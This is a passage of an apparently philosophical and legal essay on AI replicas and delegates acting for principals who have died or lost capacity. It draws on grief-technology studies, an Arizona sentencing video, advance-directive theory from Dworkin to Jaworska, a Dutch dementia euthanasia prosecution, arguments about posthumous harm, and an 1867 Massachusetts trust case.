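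Most participants found the first-person version closer and more vivid, though one preferred the third person because the first person was "almost too real". But several people began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself as somebody speaking about their relative, and nobody made the opposite mistake. If this result is general, labels on replicas will do less than designers hope, because mourners come to talk to the dead person.

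Participants also cared more about tone than about facts. One man's replica of his stepfather got the background right but opened with a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and the man could not get back into the conversation. This is a little worrying if people might rely on a replica to tell them what the dead person wanted, since they would more easily believe a mistake that sounded like the person than a true statement that didn't.

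### What it does to mourners

People have always talked to the dead, at gravesides and in letters, and grief researchers generally regard this as healthy. Morris and Brubaker point out that the dead don't usually reply, so that research is weak evidence about a replica that does. They worry that some mourners will put off adjusting to the loss, especially if the replica sends notifications prompting them to talk to it again. They also describe a "second death", when a company closes or a family stops paying and the replica disappears. HereAfter, a service that recorded people's memories for their relatives to question, announced that it would shut down, according to an August 2026 report that veda.ng cites.

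Participants in Manning and colleagues' study had similar worries, mostly about other people. One woman found her conversation with her grandmother's replica meaningful but feared that her brother, who was still asking how their grandmother could have done this to him, "could get addicted to trying to figure it out".

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people for *Remember You* (2026), all of whom had used AI imitations of a dead person outside a laboratory. The users chose what material to give the AI and corrected replies they didn't like, which gradually produced an idealised version of the person. Some later found that "memories" made up by the AI had begun to blur with real ones.

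Neither study can show whether replicas help or harm people in the end, because both relied on volunteers who were willing to try one, neither had a comparison group, and Manning and colleagues saw each person only once. The studies do give good reason to doubt that a replica simply preserves someone. According to Li and Lan, living people edit the replica, and using it then changes what they remember about the person who died.

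### A dead man's statement in court

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an army veteran, in a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI replica of her brother addressed Horcasitas. "In another life, we probably could have been friends," it said, and it went on to talk about forgiveness. Wales had written the script. She said publicly that she had not forgiven Horcasitas but thought her brother would have.

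The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video and said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested. The defence filed a notice of appeal within hours, and Horcasitas's lawyer expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had improperly relied on the video.

It is hard to say whether the video changed the sentence. If anything, a plea for forgiveness should have reduced it, and the family had also asked for the maximum. Critics are troubled that the judge responded to the forgiveness as if it were Pelkey's. The legal position was more ordinary, because Arizona allows a victim's relatives to speak at sentencing. Wales used the video to exercise that right, and the replica had no separate right to be heard.

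That arrangement is weaker when nobody has written the script. Later in 2025, Manuel Oliver arranged for a journalist to interview an AI version of his son Joaquin, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. As veda.ng notes, the avatar answered new questions. A father can take responsibility for making such an avatar, but he can't know in advance what it will say in his son's name.

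### Who owns the likeness of the dead

Privacy law gives the dead very little protection. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not cover dead people's personal data, though member states may make their own rules. Van Kempen and colleagues also note that the EU AI Act defines a deepfake by its resemblance to "existing persons", which, read literally, could exclude the dead.

Some American states go further through the right of publicity, which lets a person control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. In California the right lasts for 70 years after death and passes to heirs like other property. The legislature has since extended the right to cover digital replicas in films and sound recordings. This helps the family of a singer whose cloned voice appears on a new record, but does little about a grandson who builds a private chatbot from old text messages,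 because his use isn't commercial.

When a stranger makes a replica of a dead person, the family often has to depend on company policy. Somebody used Character.AI, a service for making chatbots, to create one that impersonated Jennifer Crecente, a young woman who had been murdered. According to van Kempen and colleagues, the company acknowledged only after a public outcry that the chatbot broke its rules.

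Heirs usually hold the right of publicity, so they can also license a replica that the dead person would have hated. A careful person can prevent this. The actor Robin Williams left the rights in his likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death. This kind of time-limited dead hand seems a sensible model. However, most people leave no instructions, and their wishes are hard to guess. In a Japanese survey of 2,749 people, summarised by van Kempen and colleagues, only about 20% would allow commercial use of their data after death, even if they were paid for it while alive. The law mostly avoids the philosophical question of whether ignoring such a wish can harm someone already dead, and instead follows the heirs' wishes.

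### How a replica could become a delegate

Unlike a replica, which only talks, a delegate has the authority to commit somebody's money or bind them to a contract. It can pay the rent for years without sounding anything like its principal, while even a very convincing replica can't buy anything.

Letting a dead person's replica act for her is technically easy, since a developer can connect a chatbot to a bank account in an afternoon. Morris and Brubaker's idea of a generative ghost already includes the ability to act. They imagine a dead novelist's ghost that keeps writing and supports the family, and one that helps settle disputes about how to read the will. Giving a replica legal authority is much harder, because a dead person can't appoint an agent and her replica can't appoint one for her. Her executor could use the replica to draft letters, but the executor would be the one acting and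 would have to answer for the result.

Families could give a replica informal authority. If three brothers ask their mother's replica who should have the piano and follow its answer, the decision takes effect without a court recognising it. That answer may reflect the mother's wishes or those of whichever brother typed in the description of her.

A replica of a dead person is more likely to start as an assistant she used while alive. Morris and Brubaker describe a busy professional who has an AI system answer her less important emails and calls in her own style and voice, so well that people believe she answered them herself. When she dies, she leaves behind a replica that already has her passwords, and nobody has to decide to build it. Morris and Brubaker recommend that designers make such a system change its behaviour when its user dies, which it can do only if somebody tells it about the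 death.

Imitating the dead woman's voice makes it less likely that anybody will notice her death. The roofing contractor might have become suspicious of a delegate that wrote stiff messages and never came to the phone. If he rings and hears her voice agree to his price, he has no reason to think she is dead. If courts treated the delegate as an agent, his lack of notice would protect him, and her sister might have to pay for the roof.

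## When a living principal loses capacity, which wishes should the delegate follow?

A dead principal cannot contradict her old instructions. A living principal who has lost capacity can, and may do so every morning.

Suppose a retired teacher, at 70, tells his AI delegate to refuse residential care and never to sell anything he owns. His lawyer writes the same terms into a durable power of attorney, so they still apply if he loses capacity. At 78 he has Alzheimer's disease and lives alone with visiting carers. An old neighbour has moved into a nearby care home, and most mornings the teacher asks the delegate to get him a room there and sell his house to pay for it. If he stays where he is, his savings will run out in five months.

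When a principal's current wishes contradict the instructions he gave before losing capacity, both are his own. Bioethicists describe this as a conflict between the "then-self" and the "now-self", and have argued about it for some forty years, mostly over the medical treatment of people with dementia.

### Two legal standards

Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, describes two standards for deciding on behalf of someone who can't. Under substituted judgment, the decision-maker tries to work out what the patient would choose if still able. Under best interests, the decision-maker asks what would be good for the patient, which traditionally means what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain.

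Under the orthodox legal view, an advance directive, a document in which a competent person gives instructions for later care, comes first. Without one, the decision-maker uses substituted judgment, and falls back on best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's values. This ranking works well for someone in a permanent coma, who has no present wishes for a directive to override. In the teacher's case, the delegate would have to refuse the room and keep the house, whatever he says in the mornings.

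### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had, years earlier, signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now caught pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

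Dworkin concluded that the directive governs. He set out most of the reasoning in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986):

1. People may make choices that harm them. One explanation is that each person usually knows best what is good for them, but this can't be the whole reason, because smokers may smoke even when they agree that they shouldn't.
2. A better explanation is that autonomy protects a person's capacity to shape a life around their own character and convictions. Dworkin calls this the integrity view.
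3. Someone with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so autonomy gives no reason to follow their present choices.
4. The directive was an exercise of that capacity, and its author never withdrew it while still competent. It therefore still binds.

Dworkin's name for this claimed right to have earlier, competent decisions govern one's later, incapacitated self is precedent autonomy.

A doctor might accept all this and still think that letting Margo die was bad for her. In his later book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin responds by dividing a person's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests are interests in enjoyable experiences, such as painting. Critical interests are interests in getting what one values, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor who loves a wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, even after he can no longer sail it. Dworkin thinks critical interests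 matter more, and that Margo still has hers although she has forgotten them. He concludes that her best interests and her autonomy both require the doctors to follow the directive.

Dworkin accepted that this has "austere consequences". He thought that doctors may find it inhumane to refuse a patient with dementia who pleads to live, but that they violate the patient's autonomy by giving in.

He also held that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision that considered the present circumstances, so a family's sense of what would have been in character isn't enough. If a delegate infers from ten years of email that its principal would have hated care homes, it may be right, but it is predicting a preference rather than following a decision the principal made.

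### Present welfare and poor foresight

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues in reply that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She reasons that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so the decision-maker should ask what would benefit the patient as they are now. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, Dresser thinks it makes no sense to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients.

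Dworkin would answer that a past interest can still be satisfied, as when someone repairs a sailor's boat for his sake. That persuades only people who already believe an interest can count when its owner will never know or care about the result.

Dresser's position is stronger because life with dementia is hard to foresee. The philosopher Emily Walsh calls dementia a transformative experience, one that changes how a person judges the life it leads to. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that people can learn a good deal by watching relatives with dementia. They add that some people would object to the change even if they knew they would be content, and quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that being happy watching the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror.

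This suggests asking the delegate why the teacher refused residential care. If he wrote "I'd be miserable there", he made a prediction, and his behaviour now can show it was wrong. If he wrote that he would rather die at home than live by somebody else's timetable, the fact that he enjoys the care home's garden doesn't show he was wrong.

### Is he still the same person?

Dresser had raised a more radical doubt in a 1986 article, drawing on Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity. On that theory, someone remains the same person over time only if enough psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, link them to their past self. Severe dementia destroys most of these connections. If Parfit is right, the person who signed the directive no longer exists, and had no right to refuse treatment for the different person who is now the patient.

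Wijsbek and Nys reply that this confuses a person with a human being. "Person" describes someone with sufficiently complex mental abilities, and a human being can lose those abilities without ceasing to exist, just as a baby exists before acquiring them. If losing one's memory ended one's existence, every case of severe dementia would create a new human being.

The identity argument also has implausible consequences for property. If the teacher no longer exists, his heirs should inherit his house while he still lives in it, and his delegate has no principal. Nobody treats dementia this way. Still, Dworkin admitted that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if identity doesn't survive dementia.

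But survival alone doesn't give the earlier self authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives but argues that people's rational concern for their own past and future selves weakens as psychological ties weaken. The teacher at 70 might then have had only a slight stake in the man he would be at 78. McMahan still sides with the earlier self when the later one is no longer a person, partly because he thinks severely demented patients have no strong interest in living on, a claim that is very contestable in Margo's case.

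### What patients can still value

*Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska 1999) opens with the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria's remark that a man "does not consist of memory alone". Autonomy in Dworkin's sense combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's disease often damages the ability to act long before the ability to value. A woman with the disease may still care deeply about her family but be unable to work out how to visit them.

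According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it in three ways. People who value something think they are right to value it, connect it with their sense of their own worth, and want it to happen whether or not they will experience it. Many patients still meet these conditions. Jaworska therefore holds that their current values have authority, and that whoever decides for them should help put those values into practice.

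A defender of Dworkin could say that such values aren't genuine. Carter compares them to the strange convictions someone might profess after taking a hallucinogenic drug, which he wouldn't want others to hold him to afterwards. But that person can disown what he said once the drug wears off, whereas Margo will never be in a position to disown her happiness.

Jaworska's view seems the best guide for the early and middle stages, when a delegate could provide much of the help she describes, such as finding the care home's number and comparing its fees. It offers less guidance for the last stage, when a patient may no longer value anything.

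### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch doctors have faced this dispute in practice. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands, but doctors are not punished if they meet statutory conditions. The patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002, the law has allowed a written directive to replace this request when the patient can no longer make it.

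In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Mrs. Cornel, whose mother had spent twelve years in an institution with the disease, had asked in an advance directive for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. But in a 2015 revision she asked for it "when I deem the time is right", which suggests that she expected to choose the moment herself.

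In the nursing home, Mrs. Cornel wandered the corridors at night, banging on doors in search of her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, she answered that this would be going too far. She did not say yes any of the three times Arends asked.

Two independent doctors agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions were met. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Mrs. Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the drugs. Accounts differ on whether her family held her down or gently laid her back.

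A review committee thought that the directive was ambiguous and that the patient's movement might have been resistance. A disciplinary court gave Arends a warning. Prosecutors then charged her, in the first such prosecution under the 2002 act, and a court in The Hague acquitted her in September 2019. The court held that Arends did not have to ask the patient to confirm the request, because the patient couldn't understand the question. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court, in *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, found no error in the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision.

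The ruling lets doctors interpret a directive using what the patient said to others, as well as its wording. But her earlier wishes don't automatically prevail. She must be suffering unbearably now, and her present behaviour can rule out euthanasia if it shows that her condition isn't the one she described. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, conclude that earlier and current interests must agree. A contented Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, although they think her directive should prevail morally.

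Such cases remain rare. In 2022, according to *No (true) right to die*, six Dutch patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia on the basis of a directive, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it. For *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026), Coers, Ronde and colleagues interviewed doctors, relatives and others about 14 requests, half of which ended in euthanasia. The doctors rarely treated the directive as sufficient and looked for signs that the patient still wanted euthanasia. One physician refused a request partly because the patient still danced, although his wife described falls and nights of shouting.

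### Ulysses directives

Some people with bipolar disorder want a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses directive. While well, the person consents to treatment during a future episode and tells clinicians to go ahead even if the person refuses it at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sing. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

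*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed explanations from 565 people with the condition. Of these, 82% favoured such directives, mostly because they thought illness distorted their decisions. Among the 65 who opposed them, 26 said that their thinking when ill was still valid. The survey went to a charity's mailing list and only about 6% responded, so it probably overstates support. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people complete one even in the Netherlands, which has had a law on them since 2008.

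Someone who recovers from a manic episode can judge whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive before the next one, but nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease to do this. To defend precedent autonomy, Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who demands a blood transfusion while temporarily deranged and would be appalled on recovering. He argued that recovery matters only as proof that the man hadn't changed his mind while competent. But recovery also means that the man will have to live with having had the transfusion, whereas Margo, who has Alzheimer's, won't recover to live with having had antibiotics.

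The teacher could have told his delegate, "If I ask to go into a home, ignore me." The delegate would then need to know when to start ignoring him. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes that a self-binding directive take effect only after an assessment finds that the patient lacks capacity. A delegate shouldn't make that assessment itself, because a mistaken finding would leave a competent principal unable to correct or dismiss the delegate.

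### The room and the house

The competing positions would have the teacher's delegate do different things:

| What governs | The room | The house |
|---|---|---|
| His earlier decision | Refuse it | Keep it |
| His present welfare | Take it if he would be better off there | Sell it if the fees require it |
| What he still values | Take it if he values his neighbour's company | Sell it if the fees require it |
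| The rights of a new person | Ignore the old refusal | Unclear, since somebody else owned it |
| Substituted judgment, with the directive first | Refuse it | Keep it while the savings last |
| A Ulysses directive | Refuse it once an assessor finds that he lacks capacity | Keep it on the same condition |

After five months, even a delegate that follows the old instructions exactly can't pay the carers without selling something, and the principal never said which instruction he would give up first.

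The two instructions also deserve different weight. Refusing residential care may express a conviction about how to live, while "sell nothing" may have been only caution about money. Jaworska argues that a relatively minor interest of the earlier self should yield to a substantial interest of the present self. The instruction to sell nothing would be much harder to set aside if he was keeping the house for a disabled daughter.

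A sensible delegate would look for reversible steps. It could ask the person who holds the teacher's power of attorney to approve a month's trial in the care home, and rent out the house rather than sell it. One doctor told Coers and colleagues about people who dreaded a nursing home but "blossomed" after a few months, while another described a patient who agreed to move and found it very unpleasant. A trial would show which of these the teacher resembles, and he would still have a home to return to.

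### Why decline is harder than death

Unlike a death, the teacher's decline has no recorded date. The date matters under Dworkin's rule because a change of mind cancels the directive only if he was still competent. Suppose he first said that the care home looked nice at 74, when he sometimes lost his keys, and asked for a room at 76, when he could no longer follow a bank statement. If either remark counts as a competent change of mind, the old refusal lapsed years ago. Even a perfect record of what he said may not show the delegate which remarks count. Coers and colleagues report that in two of the 14 Dutch cases, people questioned the directive itself because the patient appeared to have signed it too late.

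Capacity also varies with the decision. Dworkin observed that a patient who can't manage complicated business affairs may still understand a choice between staying at home and entering an institution. The teacher may therefore be competent to choose the room but not to sell the house that would pay for it. But Dworkin thought autonomy depended on a more general capacity to direct one's life, so he might have overridden even a choice the teacher understood.

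Some people are lucid in the morning and confused by evening. A delegate that obeyed every lucid instruction might book a room each morning and cancel it each evening. Dworkin denied that someone whose wishes differ from one lucid period to the next has autonomy "periodically", because he saw autonomy as a capacity to give structure to a continuing life. Following his view would stop the bookings and cancellations, but the delegate would also ignore a man who asks for the same room every morning and forgets by evening that he asked. Periodic capacity checks would help, though a check on Monday morning can't show what he understood on Sunday night.

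## Do the dead have interests that a delegate could serve?

Dworkin thought that a sailor who can no longer sail still has an interest in the survival of his wooden boat. Suppose the sailor has died. As he asked, his delegate keeps paying a boatyard $300 a month to maintain the boat, using money that would otherwise go to his niece. Nobody else cares about the boat. If the delegate stopped paying and the boat rotted, would that be bad for the sailor?

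If spending money on the boat can't benefit the dead principal, the delegate is no longer serving him and is only using up his niece's money. Philosophers who discuss whether the dead can be benefited or harmed usually assume that death ends a person's existence. Heathwood (2026) points out in *Posthumous Harm* that an afterlife would remove the puzzle, because later events could then please or upset the dead in the ordinary way.

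### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, since "when death is present, then we are not". He was writing about death itself, but his reasoning extends to whatever happens later. Applied to the boat, it runs:

1. An event harms someone only if there is a person it harms, a time at which that person is worse off, and a difference that the event makes to them.
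2. After the sailor's death there is no sailor, so he can't be worse off then.
3. Before his death there was a sailor, but nothing that happens to the boat afterwards can make a difference to him then, because causes don't work backwards.
4. There is no other time at which he could be worse off.
5. So the loss of the boat doesn't harm him.

Epicurus also had a shorter argument for the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), he believed that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for us in themselves, and the dead have no experiences. Many philosophers reject that belief. A man whose friends despise him behind his back seems badly off even if he never finds out. But the numbered argument doesn't rely on that belief, so philosophers who reject it still have to say whom the rotting boat harms, and when.

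### Nagel's undated misfortunes

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, denies that a misfortune must occur at a particular time. He argues that death is bad because it deprives people of life they would otherwise have had, not because being dead is unpleasant. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, and a contented infant isn't unfortunate. We pity him because of the life he could have led instead, which we couldn't discover by examining his state at any one moment. Nagel adds that some truths about people have no date, such as that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV.

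Deprivation alone can't explain how the rotting boat harms the sailor, since a dead man has no sailing to lose. One can consistently think that death harms people and that nothing afterwards can. To count the rotting boat as a harm to him, Nagel needs his further claim that some good and bad fortune consists in how a person is related to events outside their life. He uses this claim to explain why breaking a deathbed promise is wrong, calling the breach "an injury to the dead man". The injury has no date, so it doesn't require a later event to affect the past.

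Heathwood finds this unsatisfying. A headache is bad for someone while it hurts, and ridicule is bad for a living victim while it lasts. It would be odd if the same ridicule after his death still harmed him, but not at any particular time.

### Feinberg, Pitcher and the living victim

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, at first held that the harm occurs after death. In the 1970s he argued that the true subjects of harm are interests, some of which survive their owners. The sailor's interest in the boat would then still exist when the boat rotted, so the harm would not require backward causation. But it is hard to understand how an interest can belong to nobody. By 1984 Feinberg had abandoned the idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

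He turned instead to George Pitcher's account. As Hauskeller (2017) explains it, the victim of a posthumous harm is the "ante-mortem person", the person who was once alive. The sailor wanted his boat to last. If it rots in 2040, the desire he had in 2026 was frustrated, and he was worse off while he had that desire.

Pitcher's account doesn't involve backward causation, though it sounds as if it does. Heathwood shows why with the example of Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one wasn't her last, without having any physical effect on it. In the same way, the rotting boat makes it true that the sailor's desire was frustrated, without changing anything in his mind. Pitcher and Feinberg seem to have held that this was true all along, although nobody could have known it.

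Joan Callahan objected that a careless boatyard would then be to blame years before it did anything careless. That objection is weak, since blame can start with the careless act even if the harm came earlier. James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true, but thinks Pitcher's side still has to show that the same is true of harm. Heathwood replies that if having a frustrated desire is bad for someone, nothing more is needed. Taylor would reject that premise, because he thinks only experiences are good or bad for us.

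Ernest Partridge wrote that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". He accepted the implication that a libel doesn't harm even a living victim if it never affects that victim's life. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* gives a case of Pitcher's that makes this hard to believe. If your daughter dies in India and you haven't heard, something terrible has already happened to you, though nothing about you has changed.

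### Boonin and the boy on the roller coaster

David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) builds a defence of posthumous harm on cases of this kind. The University of Colorado Boulder's *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019) gives its three central claims:

1. An act can wrongfully harm a living person even if it has no effect on their conscious experience.
2. If so, frustrating a person's desires is one way to wrongfully harm them.
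3. If so, an act can wrongfully harm a person even if it takes place after they are dead.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the second is easier to dispute. Someone could say that secret betrayal harms a man because betrayal is bad for anyone, whatever he wants. On that view, the dead would have an interest in not being betrayed, but it wouldn't follow that the sailor has an interest in boat maintenance.

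A case from the philosopher Richard Brandt is a problem for the third claim. Brandt's six-year-old son wants to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Suppose that by then he no longer wants to. Staying at home seems to do him no harm, even though it frustrates a desire he once had. The sailor no longer wants anything either, so a defender of the claim has to explain why his old desire should count.

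One answer is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it when the time came, whereas nobody wants to be cremated on that condition. But it still seems fine to ignore the boy even if he had insisted, at six, that he wanted the ride whether or not he still liked roller coasters by then. Another answer is that the boy changed his mind and the sailor never did. But we would also ignore the boy's earlier desire if he had lost it through a blow to the head, without reconsidering anything.

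A more promising answer starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A hospital patient either had ten hours of agony yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, so perhaps we can rationally disregard past harms. Then missing the roller coaster does harm the boy, but the harm falls in his childhood, so he can ignore it at fifty. However, Pitcher places the sailor's harm in the past too, so the delegate could also ignore that. Heathwood notes some ways to avoid this conclusion. For example, it is debatable whether other people should discount a person's past suffering as readily as the person does.

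Pitcher can answer the charge of backward causation, but Brandt's example of his son is a bigger problem for him. A person can reasonably believe that events after death can harm people and still be very unsure whether that harm should affect what anybody does now.

### Harms, wrongs, rights and reassurance

People arguing about wills and deathbed promises often mix up four claims: that events can harm the dead, that people can wrong them, that the dead hold rights, and that honouring their wishes benefits the living.

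Partridge accepted that people can wrong the dead but denied that anything can harm them. Suppose a man asks to be cremated and his family buries him instead. They may have broken a promise, which could wrong him whether or not he is worse off. Taylor denies that the dead can be either wronged or harmed. Anyone who thinks a person must exist to be harmed has some reason to agree with him, since a person may also have to exist to be wronged.

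Whether the dead hold rights depends partly on what a right is. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, compares two theories. On the will theory, people hold a right only if they have some control over the matching duty, such as the power to waive it, and the dead have no such control. A delegate that went on demanding or waiving things in the sailor's name would not give him that control, because it would be either making its own choice or repeating one that he can no longer revise. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, and Bowen argues that the dead have interests for much the same reason the living do. Bowen adds that there can be duties concerning the dead that are not owed to them, just as there might be duties not to hurt animals even if animals had no rights.

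Respecting the wishes of the dead can benefit the living whether or not the dead have interests. A mother with a disabled son can plan better, and worry less, if she trusts people to keep their word after she dies. Partridge defended respect for the wishes of the dead partly on these grounds, as a kind of social contract. However, this argument justifies only as much obedience as living people need to make their plans. It also gives nobody a reason to keep a promise to a dead person if no one would ever discover the breach.

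### Lam's case against posthumous rights

In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, Lam (2019) argues that nothing justifies enforcing the wishes of the dead against the living. He begins with an inconsistency in how we treat the dead. We would never let them vote, and a founder can't bind her company to always manufacture in her home town, but after she dies, courts will enforce the conditions she attached to her money.

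People usually defend this by describing a bequest as a delayed gift. If the sailor could give his savings away on conditions while he was alive, he could also arrange to give them away after his death. Lam replies that this assumes ownership survives death. A man who has sold his boat can't give it away, and death may end ownership just as a sale does. Lam also notes that most societies have not let people leave property to whomever they like, so we can't assume that this freedom is an obvious part of ownership.

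He then considers whether ignoring people's wishes harms them by making their life's work pointless. He doubts it, but accepts it for the sake of argument and imagines a man who spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia, which killed his mother. The man's dying wish is that somebody publish his book. The people who read it think it dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die because they didn't seek proper treatment. Lam argues that if later people can harm the man by making his work pointless, they can harm him at least as much by making it deadly. Only the living can see which will happen, so he concludes that they should do whatever is best for the living, and that the fact that a dead man wanted something is no moral reason to do it.

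That conclusion goes too far. The story shows that hundreds of lives matter more than a dead man's wish, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that his wish counts for nothing. Suppose he had left a book of harmless poems that nobody wants to read, and that printing it would cost nothing. The interests of the living wouldn't settle whether to print it. If making his work pointless would harm him, that is a weak reason to print the poems. Lam is more convincing when he argues against his main target, courts enforcing expensive wishes.

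Deathbed promises test Lam's view better than manuscripts do. He treats them like other promises, which need not be kept when doing so would be too burdensome. He also suspects that no wrong would remain if we set aside the effects on living people and the promise-breaker's bad character. But that bad character includes a readiness to let the dead person down, so Lam can't set it aside without assuming that the dead can't be wronged. Suppose a friend promises to scatter the sailor's ashes off a headland, then drops the urn in a bin when nobody is looking. Most of us would say that he failed the sailor. Still, this is no argument for enforcing such promises by law. In *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, Lam observes that a widow who promised her dying husband not to remarry breaks no law if she does.

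Lam's argument is mostly about wealth and power, so it applies less easily to wishes about one's body. A cremation happens once and ties up no capital, so it gives the dead no lasting control over anyone. Living people may still have a stronger claim, as when a patient will die without a liver that a dead man wanted buried with him. Respect for a body needn't depend on the dead person's wishes. The philosopher Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that sexually abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is. If she is right, this is true even of someone who left no instructions.

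### How much the sailor's wishes should count

The boat costs $3,600 a year. If the niece needs that money to stay in college, her claim is much stronger than the sailor's, because he has at most one frustrated desire at stake, while she has desires too and will live with the result. According to Heathwood, even Aristotle, who took posthumous misfortune seriously, thought it much less harmful than similar misfortune during life.

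The main theories don't imply that the sailor's claim fades over time. On Pitcher's account, letting the boat rot frustrates the same desire whether it happens in 2040 or 2240. Kant similarly wrote that someone who slanders him a hundred years from now "injures me right now". If instead past harms give us no reason to act, the sailor's claim had no force from the day he died.

There are better grounds for letting the claims of the dead fade. Parfit suggested that only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes. If I hope a sick stranger will recover, and he does without my knowing, my life goes no better. The sailor's wish about his own boat may pass this test, but a wish about who will own the harbour in 2240 probably wouldn't. The benefit to the living also declines with time, since few people would change their plans on learning that others will ignore their instructions two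 centuries from now. And if the claims of the dead never faded, they would accumulate with every generation and leave the living less and less room for their own claims.

Some tasks are worth doing on any of these views. Suppose the sailor also told his delegate to pay his niece's college fees, return a borrowed sextant, and delete letters in which a friend had written about her illness. Epicurus, Boonin, and Lam could all readily approve, because each task benefits someone who is alive. But since the tasks are done for living people, those people can change what should happen. The niece can turn down the money, and the friend can ask for her letters back.

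Scattering the ashes costs so little that even a small chance of wronging the sailor is reason enough to do it. But unless the living gain something from keeping the boat, paying the boatyard makes sense only if a dead man's frustrated desire still matters. Even if it does, an executor could pay instead of the delegate, and could stop once the hull was beyond saving or the niece needed the money.

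## Can a delegate work out what a dead principal would have wanted?

Suppose the sailor's boatyard closes nine years after his death, and a maritime museum offers to take the boat. He told his delegate to pay the yard and never mentioned museums. A delegate that tries to do what he wanted could be aiming at any of four things:

1. His literal instruction, which was to pay that boatyard.
2. The purpose of the instruction, which was presumably to keep the boat in good repair.
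3. What he would have said on the day he died if someone had asked him about the museum.
4. What he would think now if he had lived through the nine years since.

A dead principal's instructions often match what the principal would have wanted. The two differed in an 1867 Massachusetts case, in which a man had left money to end slavery, but slavery ended before his trustees had spent it.

### Francis Jackson's antislavery money

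Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861. According to the report of the case *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, his will left $10,000 to a board of trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers and speeches to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left them another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. Some of his heirs contested the gifts, and while the judges were still considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

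The heirs argued that Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to feed or educate them, so he had got everything he wanted and his gift was over. The court disagreed. It held that he had aimed at the moral education of the public and, ultimately, at better lives for Black Americans, and that neither aim was complete. It also compared the gift with another in the same will, for women's rights, which Jackson wanted to continue only until women had equal rights with men. He had set no such end for the antislavery fund. (The women's rights gift failed anyway, because the court held that paying for a change in the law is not a charity.)

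A court official called a master then had to find a use for the money. Four of the seven trustees wanted to split the larger fund between the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper, and a commission that ran schools for freed people in the South. The other three wanted to give it all to the commission. The master rejected the newspaper, which had at most 3,000 readers and now campaigned for equal political rights and the impeachment of the president. The court agreed and sent the money to the schools. It gave what remained of the smaller fund, $1,049.90, to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

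| What the trustees might follow | Where the larger fund goes |
|---|---|
| His literal instruction | To his heirs, since there is no slavery left to campaign against |
| His purpose, as the court described it | To schools for freed people |
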